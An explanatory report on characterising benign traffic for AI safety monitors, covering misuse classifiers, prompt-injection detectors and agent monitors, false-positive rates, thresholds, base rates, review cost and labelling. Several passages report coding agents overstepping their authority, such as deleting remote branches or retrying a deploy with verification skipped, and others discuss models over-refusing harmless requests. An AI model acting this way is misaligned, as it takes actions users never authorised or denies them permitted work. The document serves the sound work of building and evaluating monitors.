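# Characterizing normal traffic for AI safety monitoring

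## What a safety monitor does and how its errors are measured

A safety monitor is a system that reads a model's inputs, outputs, internal activations or actions and flags cases that look harmful. AI developers run monitors on their own products, and companies that build on those products often add more. A flag can block a request, pass it to a weaker model or send a transcript to a human reviewer. It can also stop an agent, a model that carries out a task by calling tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account.

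Nearly everything a monitor reads is legitimate. People ask about code, homework and lab results, and agents read files and run tests. The requests, documents and agent runs that the monitor should not flag are its benign traffic. Characterizing normal traffic means describing this majority well enough to know how often the monitor will flag it by mistake, and to keep that rate at the level the operator wants.

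### Three kinds of monitor

Misuse classifiers are meant to detect requests for help with something like a weapon or a cyberattack. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs classifiers on every user request to Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and a less capable model may answer most requests that trip one. For cyberattacks, Anthropic trains the classifiers to distinguish four categories of work. Ransomware is a prohibited use. The second category includes penetration testing and exploit development, which are routine work for security professionals, but Anthropic expects to block these too until it has better ways to limit access to known good actors. Scanning publicly accessible systems counts as low-risk, and debugging or managing patches as benign. The blocking threshold doesn't match the category boundaries exactly, because Anthropic sets it so that a request "has to look very clearly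 safe" to get through. Anthropic calls the range of probably harmless requests blocked as a result a safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Injection detectors screen text that an agent is about to read for prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in text such as a calendar entry or product review. They can also flag harmless text when there is no attacker. In a simulated banking task described in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), a user asks an agent to change a password and pay a bill, and the password tool returns the message "Password updated." PIGuard, a publicly available detector, scores that message 1.00, the top of its scale. If the deployment drops whatever the detector flags, the user's task fails. Across the fifteen detectors Liu tested, the share of harmless tool outputs flagged ranged from zero to over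 90%.

Agent monitors read some or all of a trajectory, the full record of an agent's run with its messages, tool calls and results. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In "auto mode", a classifier decides instead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, which might persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the tool results, through which injected instructions would enter. Much of what the classifier has to stop is over-eager action. For example, a user once asked for a clean-up of old branches (parallel versions of a codebase), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, when the user may have meant only the local copies. The classifier's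 job is hard because such commands are also part of ordinary work.

### From a score to a decision

Most monitors produce a score rather than a direct yes or no, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the score raises an alarm. Even a general-purpose language model can produce such a score. Liu asked two of these models whether a tool output was meant to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for, and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the score.

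Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also disturbs more innocent people. Some monitors set the threshold through the wording of an instruction. The first stage of auto mode's classifier answers yes or no without reasoning, and Anthropic told it to "err on the side of blocking". It flagged 8.5% of benign tool calls and missed 6.6% of a set of real over-eager actions. A slower second stage reasons about whatever the first stage flagged. Adding it cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

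A monitor's false positive rate also depends on what counts as a flag. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own defence for models that connect to tools through that protocol, a common standard. Their system could allow a request, block it or refer it to a person. In one configuration, it flagged 11.70% of benign requests if referrals count as flags, and 1.51% if only blocks do. Readers need to know whether such a figure includes referrals, because a referral takes up a reviewer's time while a block takes up the user's.

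### Four measures and one table

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 cases, 50 of them harmful, with these results (the counts are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Benign | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases that it flags, here 19 of 950, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 40 of 59, or about 68%. The other 32% of flagged cases are false alarms, a figure that is easy to confuse with the FPR. Precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is harmful (5% here). When harm is rarer, precision drops even if TPR and FPR stay the same. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the monitor flags, rightly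 or wrongly, here 5.9%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random benign one, and it does not depend on the threshold. Here it is the share of the 47,500 possible pairs of one harmful and one benign case (50 × 950) in which the harmful case scores higher. The 40 caught cases must outscore the 931 benign cases that passed, and the 10 missed cases cannot outscore the 19 false alarms, but the table doesn't show which case scored higher in the remaining pairs. AUROC could therefore be as low as 0.78 or as high as 0.996.

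A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks at a low FPR. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. On one family of jailbreaks against the model Llama-2, a detector had an AUROC of 0.942 but caught only 11.4% of the attacks when the threshold was set to flag 5% of benign prompts. These results are compatible because an AUROC of 0.942 means that an attack outscores about 94% of benign prompts on average, and it has to outscore about 95% to raise an alarm at that threshold. Most of the attacks scored just below the threshold, so detection rose from 11.4% to 100% when the realized FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

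### Why benign data fix the threshold

The basic rule for placing a threshold is short. The operator chooses a false-positive budget, the highest FPR they will accept. They collect a calibration set of benign cases, run the detector on it, and put the threshold at the score that only the budgeted share of those cases exceeds. Tehabsim and colleagues state it as a quantile, which in slightly simplified notation is

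τ = Q(1 − α) of { s(x) : x ∈ C }

where C is the calibration set, s(x) is the score of case x, α is the budget, and Q(1 − α) is the value that a share 1 − α of the scores do not exceed. The monitor flags a new case when its score is greater than τ. With the 950 benign cases above and a budget of 2%, the operator sorts the scores from the top, allows 19 alarms, and sets the threshold at the twentieth-highest score.

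This rule sets the threshold using only benign scores. The detector may have been trained on attacks, which affects the scores it assigns, but no attack data are used to choose the threshold. If the calibration set consists of tidy, easy prompts, their scores will tend to be low, and so will the threshold. Real users will then set off more alarms than the budget allows, even though the detector hasn't changed. Attack data are used afterwards to measure the TPR at that threshold.

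Operators do not have to choose a threshold by fixing the FPR first. The detectors in Liu's comparison have a default threshold of 0.5, which does not guarantee any particular FPR on a given operator's traffic. An operator worried about a catastrophe may instead require a certain TPR and accept the resulting false alarms. Anthropic's wide safety margin for Fable 5 looks like a choice of this kind. Even then, the operator needs benign data to measure the FPR.

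### Is the benign side neglected?

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports that evaluations of injection detectors typically give a single aggregate score and seldom measure false positives on benign inputs. The usual score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, which can be high even when a monitor raises many false alarms. On a test set that is half attacks, a monitor that catches 98% of the attacks and flags 5% of the harmless cases, or one in twenty, gets an F1 of 0.97.

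Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed six published defences for tool-connected models and found a usable false positive rate for three. Two of the others had no reported rate, and the figures reported for the third were for its attack-testing software rather than the defence.

Other papers do report an FPR but measure it on text unlike real traffic, so their figures are weak evidence of how often a monitor would raise false alarms on a public chatbot. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives average FPRs of 0.04% and 0.01% for its monitor's checks on the responses of two models, using five public datasets that include maths problems, programming exercises and science questions. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports an average below 1.5% over seven benchmarks, but school maths and code, on which the detector made no mistakes, lower that average considerably. On Alpaca, a set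 of general instructions that is probably the closest of the seven to everyday requests, the detector flagged between 2.9% and 6.1%, depending on the underlying model.

The charge fits developers less well, since false positives annoy paying customers. For auto mode, Anthropic measured the false positive rate on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, but the 17% miss rate on only 52 real over-eager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. The company also launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that later changes reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's testing, though this relative drop doesn't show what share of harmless biology questions the classifier still catches.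 Before the launch, the outside testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

Developers do not always report an FPR, however. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands planted in a study with 1,053 paid testers, while the testers caught 13.6%, but it gives no FPR. The closest figure it gives is that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a denial. This is a flag rate per session, so it does not show how many of the denials were correct.

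Researchers now also test monitors on benchmarks built to measure over-refusal, the tendency of some models to turn down harmless requests that sound dangerous. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that the safety classifier Llama Guard rejected 22 of 1,000 prompts from one of these benchmarks, OR-Bench. The benchmarks are an imperfect fit for monitors because, as Shire and Kim point out, a person can often rephrase a request that a model has refused, while a request blocked by a detector never reaches the model.

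Much of the 2026 work on detectors treats false alarms as a main result. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, reports the false-positive rate (FPR) alongside F1. Even Claude Opus 5.5, which had the lowest FPR among the frontier models, rejected around 4 to 5% of benign pages. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) uses the false-alarm rate as one of its three measures. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes how well a detector ranks prompts from how well it classifies them under a limit on false positives. Six defences and a handful of papers are too few to show how often researchers measure false alarms on the traffic a monitor will actually meet.

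The quantile rule suggests an order of work for building or judging a monitor. The operator first sets an alarm budget, based on how many alarms reviewers can read and how many interruptions users will tolerate. The operator then defines benign use, which is awkward for work like exploit development but necessary for labeling a sample of traffic. That sample is used to set each candidate detector's threshold to the same budget, so the operator can choose among the detectors by what they catch. The monitor needs upkeep from launch onward because legitimate use keeps changing and the calibration set does not.

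## Working out how many alarms will be false and what they cost

To set an alarm budget, an operator needs to know how many alarms a given FPR will produce and how many of them will be false. The operator can calculate both from the base rate, the TPR and the FPR.

### Precision when harm is rare

A monitor flags some of the harmful traffic correctly and some of the benign traffic by mistake, so

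flag rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

Dividing the first term by the flag rate gives precision:

precision = (base rate × TPR) / flag rate

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alarm given harm into the probability of harm given an alarm.

Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million exchanges a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful (the figures are invented). That makes 100 harmful exchanges, of which a monitor with a TPR of 90% catches 90. If its FPR is 0.05%, it also flags about 5,000 of the 9,999,900 benign ones. Precision is 90 out of 5,090, or 1.8%, so about 98% of alarms are false even though the monitor flags only 1 in 2,000 benign exchanges.

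| FPR | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Precision | Hours to review the false alarms, at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 90 | 0.09% | 8,333 |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 90 | 1.8% | 417 |
| 0.0009% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 7.5 |

The last row works backwards from a target of half the alarms being right. To meet it, the monitor can raise only 90 false alarms, and 90 out of 9,999,900 is about 0.0009%, or nine in a million.

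Raising the TPR barely helps. A monitor that caught all 100 harmful exchanges would have a precision of 2.0%, whereas halving the FPR to 0.025% would bring it to 3.5%. The same rule written as odds shows why:

precision / (1 − precision) = base rate / (1 − base rate) × TPR / FPR

A monitor affects precision only through the ratio of its TPR to its FPR, which is 1,800 in the 0.05% case. A change in the base rate therefore changes every monitor's precision but not how the monitors rank, as *HALLMARK* (2026) points out for tools that detect invented citations. If 2% of citations are invented, only 4.0% of the citations GPT-5.1 flags are invented, but a tool with higher precision than GPT-5.1 at that base rate also has higher precision at any other.

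Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), an expanded version of a 1999 conference paper, brought the argument into computer security. Axelsson, who credited the idea to Matthews, imagined a small site with a few dozen computers that write a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 belong to an attack. With an FPR of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms are correct if the detector catches everything, and 58% are correct at a more realistic TPR of 70%. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2% even if the detector misses nothing. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks.

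He compared published detectors with this standard and found that the best came close, but several had FPRs between ten and a thousand times too high. He also suspected that the largest test of the time overstated how well its entrants performed. Its organisers had varied the attacks between training and testing, but he conjectured that they had kept the background traffic the same.

Axelsson called his base rate subjective, and estimates of precision still depend heavily on the rate chosen. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of agents that go rogue, reports that a language model acting as judge had a TPR of 95.4% and an FPR of 5.6%. It puts the judge's precision at 60%, assuming that 8.1% of agent runs are rogue, as in its test set. If 1 run in 100,000 were rogue, the same judge would be right about once in 5,900 alarms. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can foresee an agent's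 unethical behaviour from a partial trajectory, assumes a base rate of 8%. This is a rate of malicious user requests, used as the nearest available proxy for the rate of misbehaving agents. Even at that base rate, no model met the benchmark's minimum standard of catching 75% of the bad cases with 70% precision, which would require an FPR of about 2.8%.

A base rate near 8% seems very high for a service with millions of ordinary users, though it may be right for some products. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, argue that benchmarks contain far more misuse than deployments do, and that precision or F1 measured on them is a poor guide to real use. Estimates of precision can also be too pessimistic if they assume too little misuse. In the chatbot example, if 1 exchange in 1,000 were harmful, perhaps because the operator also counted milder violations,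 precision at an FPR of 0.05% would be 64%.

### What the flag rate reveals about the FPR

An operator can calculate the flag rate from the logs without labelling anything. Because false alarms are only part of all alarms, the FPR is at most the flag rate divided by (1 − base rate). When harm is rare, this limit is almost the same as the flag rate.

The more flags are correct, the further the FPR falls below the ceiling. Suppose a monitor flags 0.3% of exchanges. If 0.3% of the traffic is harmful, every flag could be correct and the FPR could be zero. If only 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, nearly every flag is false and the FPR is about 0.3%. Pramod and colleagues treat nearly all flagged traffic in deployment as false alarms because misuse is rare. That seems reasonable for weapons, but less so for insults or sexual content, where violations may be common. An operator who doesn't know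 the base rate has to label a sample of the flags to estimate how many are false.

Labelling a sample of flags can show that most of them are false. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, looked for abuse directed at chatbots in 777,453 English conversations, most of them from a site where people compare models. Two detectors, a list of hostile word patterns and the harassment labels of OpenAI's moderation classifier, together flagged 3.00% of user messages. The researchers had a language model label samples of those flags, and from the results they estimated that flagged messages with real mistreatment made up 0.90% of all messages. About 70% of the flags were therefore false, which puts the FPR at roughly 2%. Visitors to such a site often set out to provoke the models, so neither percentage is likely to hold for an ordinary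 chatbot.

Finding no false alarms in a small test set doesn't establish the FPR either. *SITO* (2026), an outside test of a commercial text-safety service, found none in three of six categories of harm. But it had only 115 to 118 harmless English cases in each category, too few to rule out an FPR of 3.2%. At that rate, only one flag in five would be correct if 1% of messages were harmful. To support the 0.0009% FPR in the table, an operator would need about 330,000 harmless cases with no false alarms.

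### What a false alarm costs

At five minutes each, the 5,000 false alarms take 417 hours to review, which would occupy 52 people for an eight-hour shift without breaks. Counting the true alarms too, the operator spends about 4.7 hours of review on each harmful exchange it finds. That much time is easily justified if the exchange is an attempt to make a pathogen, but clearly excessive if it is an insult.

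Small errors in the estimated FPR create a lot of extra work. In an example from *ConformalGuard* (2026), a filter with an FPR of 1% sends 500 legitimate emails to analysts every day. If the true rate is 1.5%, it sends 750, but the difference would hardly show up in a test with equal numbers of good and bad emails.

An operator can also start from review capacity and work out the highest FPR it allows. Twenty reviewers who each read 12 alarms an hour can review 1,920 in an eight-hour day, which in the chatbot example allows an FPR of about 0.018%. Pramod and colleagues also start from review capacity, but they test monitors at an FPR of up to 10%. On 10,000 agent runs a day, that could mean 1,000 false alarms, each with a transcript that may be dozens of messages long. Some monitors couldn't meet even this limit. In the prompt-injection test, one that judged the content of whole conversations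 gave its top score to so many benign runs that its FPR was at least 63% at any threshold that raised alarms at all.

Reviewers also get tired, and then they miss the real cases. Axelsson knew of no experiments on this in intrusion detection, so he borrowed from research on power stations, paper mills and large ships. He took it to suggest that most operators would have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. He also repeated old advice that burglars should get past an alarm system during normal operation, when guards are used to false alarms and likely to be lax. This evidence is indirect and doesn't establish what share of false alarms would make people who read AI transcripts lose faith, but at a precision of 1.8%, about 98% of alarms are false, which is far more than half.

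If a monitor blocks the messages it flags, someone who sends 50 messages on each of 250 working days would have about six wrongly blocked a year at an FPR of 0.05%, and one every other working day at 1%. These are averages, and false alarms are not spread evenly across users. A security engineer or a virologist may get several in an afternoon while most people never get one. The first people to lose trust will often be the professionals who find the product most useful.

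The FPR an operator can tolerate therefore depends on the response to an alarm. Logging a case for later analysis takes storage and slightly reduces privacy, so an FPR of several percent may do no harm. Escalation lets a stranger read a private conversation. A block interrupts legitimate work, though the user can often rephrase or go elsewhere. A ban can cut a person off from their work and their history, so it calls for much stronger evidence than one score above a threshold.

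According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 0.4% of all bans. That is roughly a minimum for wrongful bans, because most banned users never appealed. If the bans that weren't appealed were wrong as often as those that were, Anthropic wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The real figure is probably lower, since users with a good case have more reason to appeal. Neither number measures a classifier's precision, because Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or its rules on supported regions.

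Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals in the second half of 2024, a success rate of about 4%. That rate has since risen to almost 11%. More mistaken bans or a more generous appeals process could explain the rise.

Missing a real threat can also lead to terrible harm. In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account for human review, and OpenAI banned the user but did not tell the police. *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported that Canadian police allege the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the reviewers had not seen the credible and imminent planning that the company then required for a referral. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria and would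 now refer the account. The monitor and the human review both worked, but the threshold for referral failed. OpenAI had set it high partly to protect the privacy of other users, and a lower threshold will presumably send the police to more people who were never going to hurt anyone.

### When acting on an alarm breaks even

If acting on a true alarm has benefit b and acting on a false one does harm c, then acting on alarms is worthwhile when precision is greater than c / (b + c). At a precision of 1.8%, the benefit of stopping one harmful exchange must be more than about 56 times the harm of acting on one false alarm.

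*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) works out this balance for monitors that watch robots. In its simulations, an AI model steers a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. One of the monitors raises an alarm when the arm has barely moved for too long. The robot then stops, resets the scene and tries again. The paper measures every cost in resets, and counts the time a typical successful attempt takes as a tenth of a reset.

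A correct alarm saves little under these assumptions. A failing attempt needs a reset with or without an alarm, so the alarm saves only the steps left before the timeout at step 220. With the control model OpenVLA-OFT, the monitor caught failures at step 133 on average, which saved 87 steps, or the equivalent of about 0.09 resets. A false alarm interrupts an attempt that would have succeeded. It adds one reset, plus the equivalent of about 0.30 resets for completing the task from a fresh start, minus about 0.06 for the steps that the interrupted attempt no longer uses. The total is 1.24 resets, or 14 times what a correct alarm saves.

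The break-even false-alarm rate is the FPR at which total savings equal total losses. In simplified notation,

f* = p / (1 − p) × d × s / c

where p is the share of attempts that fail (13.7%), d is the share of failures that the monitor catches (87.9%), s is the saving from each caught failure and c is the cost of each false alarm. The result is 1.01%. The researchers had tuned the monitor for an FPR of 5%, and on new attempts they measured 7.25%. Each completed task cost about 28% more than it would have with no monitor at all.

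Those figures imply a precision of about 66%, so about two in three alarms were right. Acting on them still wasn't worth it, because breaking even required a precision of about 93%. Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would have needed an FPR no higher than 2.8 to 3.3% to break even.

The excess cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13, depending on the monitor and the control model, when the arm responded to an alarm by pausing, letting go of any object and pulling back instead of starting over. But no monitor clearly beat doing nothing in the two main set-ups. With a deliberately weakened robot that failed 34% of the time, a different monitor lowered the cost in some tests.

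These results come from simulation with assumed costs, and the worst failures were time-outs. If a failing robot could injure someone, each caught failure would save far more and the break-even rate would be much higher. The formula should also apply to software agents whose operator restarts a run after an alarm, but the 1.01% figure will not.

### When low precision is good enough

With a precision of 1.8%, a reviewer is almost 1,800 times more likely to find harm in a flagged exchange than in one picked at random, since only 0.001% of all exchanges are harmful. If alarms only rank cases for review, nobody gets blocked by mistake, and staff can start with the highest scores and stop when they run out of time. Staff who read 500 of the 5,090 alarms at random would find about nine harmful exchanges, and they should find more with a good ranking.

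Ranking the flagged cases works only if their scores still separate the harmful ones from the benign ones. A high AUROC is weak evidence of that, because most of the benign cases used to compute it are easy ones that never get flagged. The review must also be able to wait, so ranking suits an investigator looking for an organised fraud campaign but is no use for stopping an agent that is about to delete a database.

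Operators can also use a cascade, in which a second monitor that is more expensive to run rechecks whatever the first one flags. In the chatbot example, the second monitor would read about 5,090 exchanges a day instead of 10 million, so it can be slow. If it kept 90% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones, 81 true alarms and 50 false ones would remain, a precision of 62%.

The 1% figure is doubtful because the first stage has already misclassified every benign case that reaches the second, and the second may well misclassify it for the same reason. If 30% of the false alarms got through the second stage, precision would be only 5%. The second stage can also throw out real cases, as it did in Claude Code's auto mode.

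The chatbot study by Zeng and colleagues shows the same trade-off. Of the messages that only the moderation classifier flagged, 8.1% were hostile to the assistant, compared with 35.0% of those the word list also flagged. Requiring both to flag a message would have removed about 80% of the classifier's harassment flags, but by these estimates it would also have missed about half of the hostile messages among them.

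A cautious second stage may leave most false positives in place. *SIRF* (2026) describes a content-risk system in commercial use, in which a second model escalates the cases it is confident are bad, releases those it is confident are good and leaves the rest under the original restriction. The second model escalated about 10% of the first model's hits and released about 20% of its false positives.

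Pooling evidence per account can do much more, at least in theory. Suppose each account in the chatbot example makes 1,000 exchanges a month, which gives 300,000 accounts. Suppose also that the month's 3,000 harmful exchanges come from 300 people who make ten each. At an FPR of 0.05%, an innocent account has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm in a month, so acting on a single flag would affect far too many innocent users. If the operator acts only after five flags, about 52 innocent accounts reach that threshold by chance, and nearly all 300 misusers reach it too. Precision rises from 1.8% to about 85%.

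The calculation assumes that misusers come back repeatedly on the same account. Someone who asks one dangerous question, or spreads ten over ten accounts, never reaches five flags. The calculation also assumes that false alarms are spread randomly across accounts. If 1% of accounts, belonging to people like security engineers and toxicologists, instead produce half of the false alarms, each of those 3,000 accounts collects about 25 a month, and practically all of them reach five flags. Precision then falls to about 9%, and most of the innocent people the operator accuses are professionals doing their jobs.

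Real systems show milder versions of both effects. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors of AI-written text on essays from before ChatGPT's release, so any detection was almost certainly false. The false positive rate was higher per applicant than per essay because each applicant had submitted several essays. False positives accumulate in the same way when a monitor checks an agent at every step of a long run.

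*Let Them Steal* (2026) simulated legitimate heavy users to test a system that adds up suspicion over a session to catch people trying to copy a model. None of them triggered an alarm at a threshold of 0.6. The users who came closest asked for many definitions in quick succession, as a student might before an exam, and 5% of their scores were above 0.57. An operator who wants to pool evidence therefore needs to know how false alarms are distributed across users, especially how many the heaviest legitimate users trigger.

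## Deciding what counts as benign

A monitor's FPR depends on which cases the operator calls benign. Three definitions are in use, and people often run them together. A case may count as benign because the operator's policy permits it, because it is typical of the product's users, or because nobody has labelled it as an attack. The three agree on most traffic, such as a request to fix a spreadsheet formula, but they part on awkward cases like these invented ones:

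| Case | Permitted by policy? | Typical of users? | Free of an attack label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vet asks a general chatbot how much antifreeze would kill a dog | Yes | No | Yes |
| A pupil asks a homework tutor to write a whole essay, which the operator forbids | No | Yes | Yes |
| A product review hides an instruction to an agent, and nobody has noticed | No | No | Yes |
| A security team sends a known jailbreak to its own product as a test | Yes | No | No |

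For a monitor, "benign" should mean permitted, because the monitor's purpose is to enforce a policy. Typicality matters for sampling, since it determines how often each kind of permitted case should appear in the data used to estimate a false positive rate (FPR). A missing attack label is only evidence that a case is benign, and it is weak evidence if nobody checked for an attack. The benign labels in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that Tehabsim and colleagues used for calibration, come from an automatic process.

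### Intent, instructions and authority

For a misuse classifier, a permitted request and a prohibited one can have the same wording. In *ORFuzz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 20 volunteers to rate prompts for harm. One prompt asked how to make a convincing replica of a university degree "for a prop or display". Half the raters thought it benign, and the other half suspected diploma fraud. The raters couldn't determine the person's intent from the wording, and neither can a monitor. A usable policy has to replace intent with things a labeller can assess, such as evidence of the purpose in the conversation and how much damage the answer could do if the stated purpose were a lie.

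Dual-use work, such as exploit development, probably needs its own category. Otherwise, whether a blocked request counts as a false positive or a success depends on whether the operator labels such work benign or prohibited. Reporting these blocks separately shows how much dual-use work is being blocked, which either total would hide.

Injection detectors can't treat every instruction as suspicious, because legitimate documents are full of instructions. Setup guides contain commands to run, and colleagues' emails contain requests for files. Such text is benign when following it would serve what the user asked for. "Run the installer" is harmless in the guide to a package that the user wants installed, but very odd in a restaurant review. Whether text is benign therefore depends on the user's task as well as the text. The detectors that Shire and Kim tested read only a single piece of text,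 so they cannot fully apply this definition.

For agents, "benign" may mean that a run succeeded, that it stayed within the user's authority, or that it looks like most other runs. An agent that reads the right files, runs the tests and never finds the bug has failed, but a monitor for unauthorised actions shouldn't flag it. An unauthorised action can also succeed. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with an option that skips verification. The retry might have worked, and it would be usual if agents did it every day, but nobody had authorised it. A detector fitted to trusted successful runs would learn to treat any such shortcuts in them as benign.

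Whether an action was authorised is hard to label because users seldom list what is off-limits. Anthropic instructs auto mode's classifier to check whether the user authorised an action, not just whether it relates to the user's goal. A user who asks "Can we fix this?" has asked a question and has not authorised a fix. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said earlier as consent.

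A user's explicit request may not be enough to make a run benign. In a test case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asks an agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool, which also overwrites a source file. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested. The run would be labeled benign based on the command but harmful based on its effects. Labeling by effects seems better, because otherwise the benign sample would include runs that destroyed the user's work.

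*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) applies "benign" to tasks instead of runs. Under its definition, a task is benign if the prompt is not adversarial and the agent could complete it without exceeding its scope. Agents can still overstep on such tasks, so the resulting runs may not all be benign.

### Hard negatives and ordinary traffic

A hard negative is a benign case that closely resembles a harmful one, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Ordinary traffic is whatever users send, in the proportions they send it. An operator needs the false positive rate (FPR) on ordinary traffic to predict the number of false alarms per day. The FPR on hard negatives helps show which legitimate users will face most of them.

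A classifier's false positive rate (FPR) can be very different on ordinary prompts and on benign security questions. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) kept the two sets separate, and one of their classifiers flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts but 14.09% of benign cybersecurity questions. Mixing the sets half and half would give 7.2%, which is far from the rate for either group. If security questions were 1% of real traffic and everything else behaved like the coding prompts, the overall FPR would be 0.44%, and about a third of the false alarms would come from security questions.

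Hard negatives are too rare to collect easily from random traffic, so researchers usually write them. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe prompts, 25 for each of ten kinds of misleading resemblance. Some prompts use a word with a harmless second meaning, like "coke" for the drink. Others ask how to build a weapon in a video game or request a fictional character's private details. The researchers also made 200 unsafe counterparts by changing as little as possible, for example turning "kill a Python process" into "kill a person". These identify models that do well on the safe prompts only because they answer everything.

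Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, thought XSTest had become too easy and automated the writing and checking of prompts. A language model wrote 2,000 toxic prompts in each of ten categories and rewrote each one into five that should sound harmful without being so. Three other models voted on the results, and the researchers kept the prompts that the majority judged safe. When a prompt failed the vote, a model without safety moderation answered it, and the researchers kept the prompt if the judges found the answer safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, plus a hard subset of around 1,000 that at least three leading models had refused.

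The hard subset appears to contain many prompts that models were right to refuse. Zhang and colleagues' volunteers classified about half of a 10% sample as harmful. In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three experts relabel 150 prompts from the hard subset and 150 from OR-Bench's toxic set. The error rates they report imply that 56 of the 150 supposedly safe prompts, or 37%, were harmful. One was a request for ways to make illicit funds look legitimate in financial records.

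This evidence is not fully independent, because two researchers worked on both papers and each paper promotes a rival method. Zhou and colleagues also criticise the test cases from *ORFuzz*, almost half of which ask the model to repeat a sentence that is often malicious.

Cui and colleagues estimated that only about 1.8% of prompts would be harmful after moderation. That could be true of the full collection even if a large share of the hard subset is harmful, because 1.8% of 80,000 is 1,440, more than the number of prompts in the subset. Models refuse harmful prompts more often than safe ones, so selecting prompts that several models refused tends to concentrate the harmful ones.

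XSTest's labels have proved more reliable. On average, about 17% of Zhang and colleagues' raters found a safe XSTest prompt harmful, compared with 53% for the hard subset of OR-Bench. *CourtGuard* (2026) attributes disputes over XSTest labels to overcautious judges and ambiguity rather than systematic mislabelling. But three of the five models that Zhang and colleagues tested wrongly refused none of the XSTest prompts in the sample, so the set may no longer distinguish good systems from very good ones. Good results on one set also don't guarantee good results on the other. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that several models refused safe prompts much more often on XSTest than on OR-Bench.

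### Who applies the labels

Domain experts are the obvious choice when the policy depends on technical detail, but they are slow and also make mistakes. For *ScopeJudge* (2026), experts labelled every tool call in 100 runs by security-testing agents as in or out of scope, which took about 4,900 judgements at an average of 49 calls per run. In Cui and colleagues' comparison, experts passed 8% of toxic prompts as safe and rejected 5.3% of safe ones, compared with 16% and 4% for the three-model vote. Workers without the experts' knowledge did worse than the models.

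Ordinary raters also disagree with each other. Zhang and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.552 for their volunteers, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

Model judges are cheap, but their quality varies widely. On Zhou and colleagues' 300 prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected 3.9% of the safe ones, GPT-4o-mini 38%, and Qwen3Guard, a small model built for safety classification, 75%. An operator who cleaned a benign sample with either of the last two would throw out many of the difficult cases and underestimate the FPR. In the extreme case, a monitor used to filter its own test set will have an FPR of zero. Agreement between judges also depends on what they are judging. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, two judges agreed closely on which safe prompts a model had refused, but their scores for harmful compliance correlated at only 0.356 on borderline outputs.

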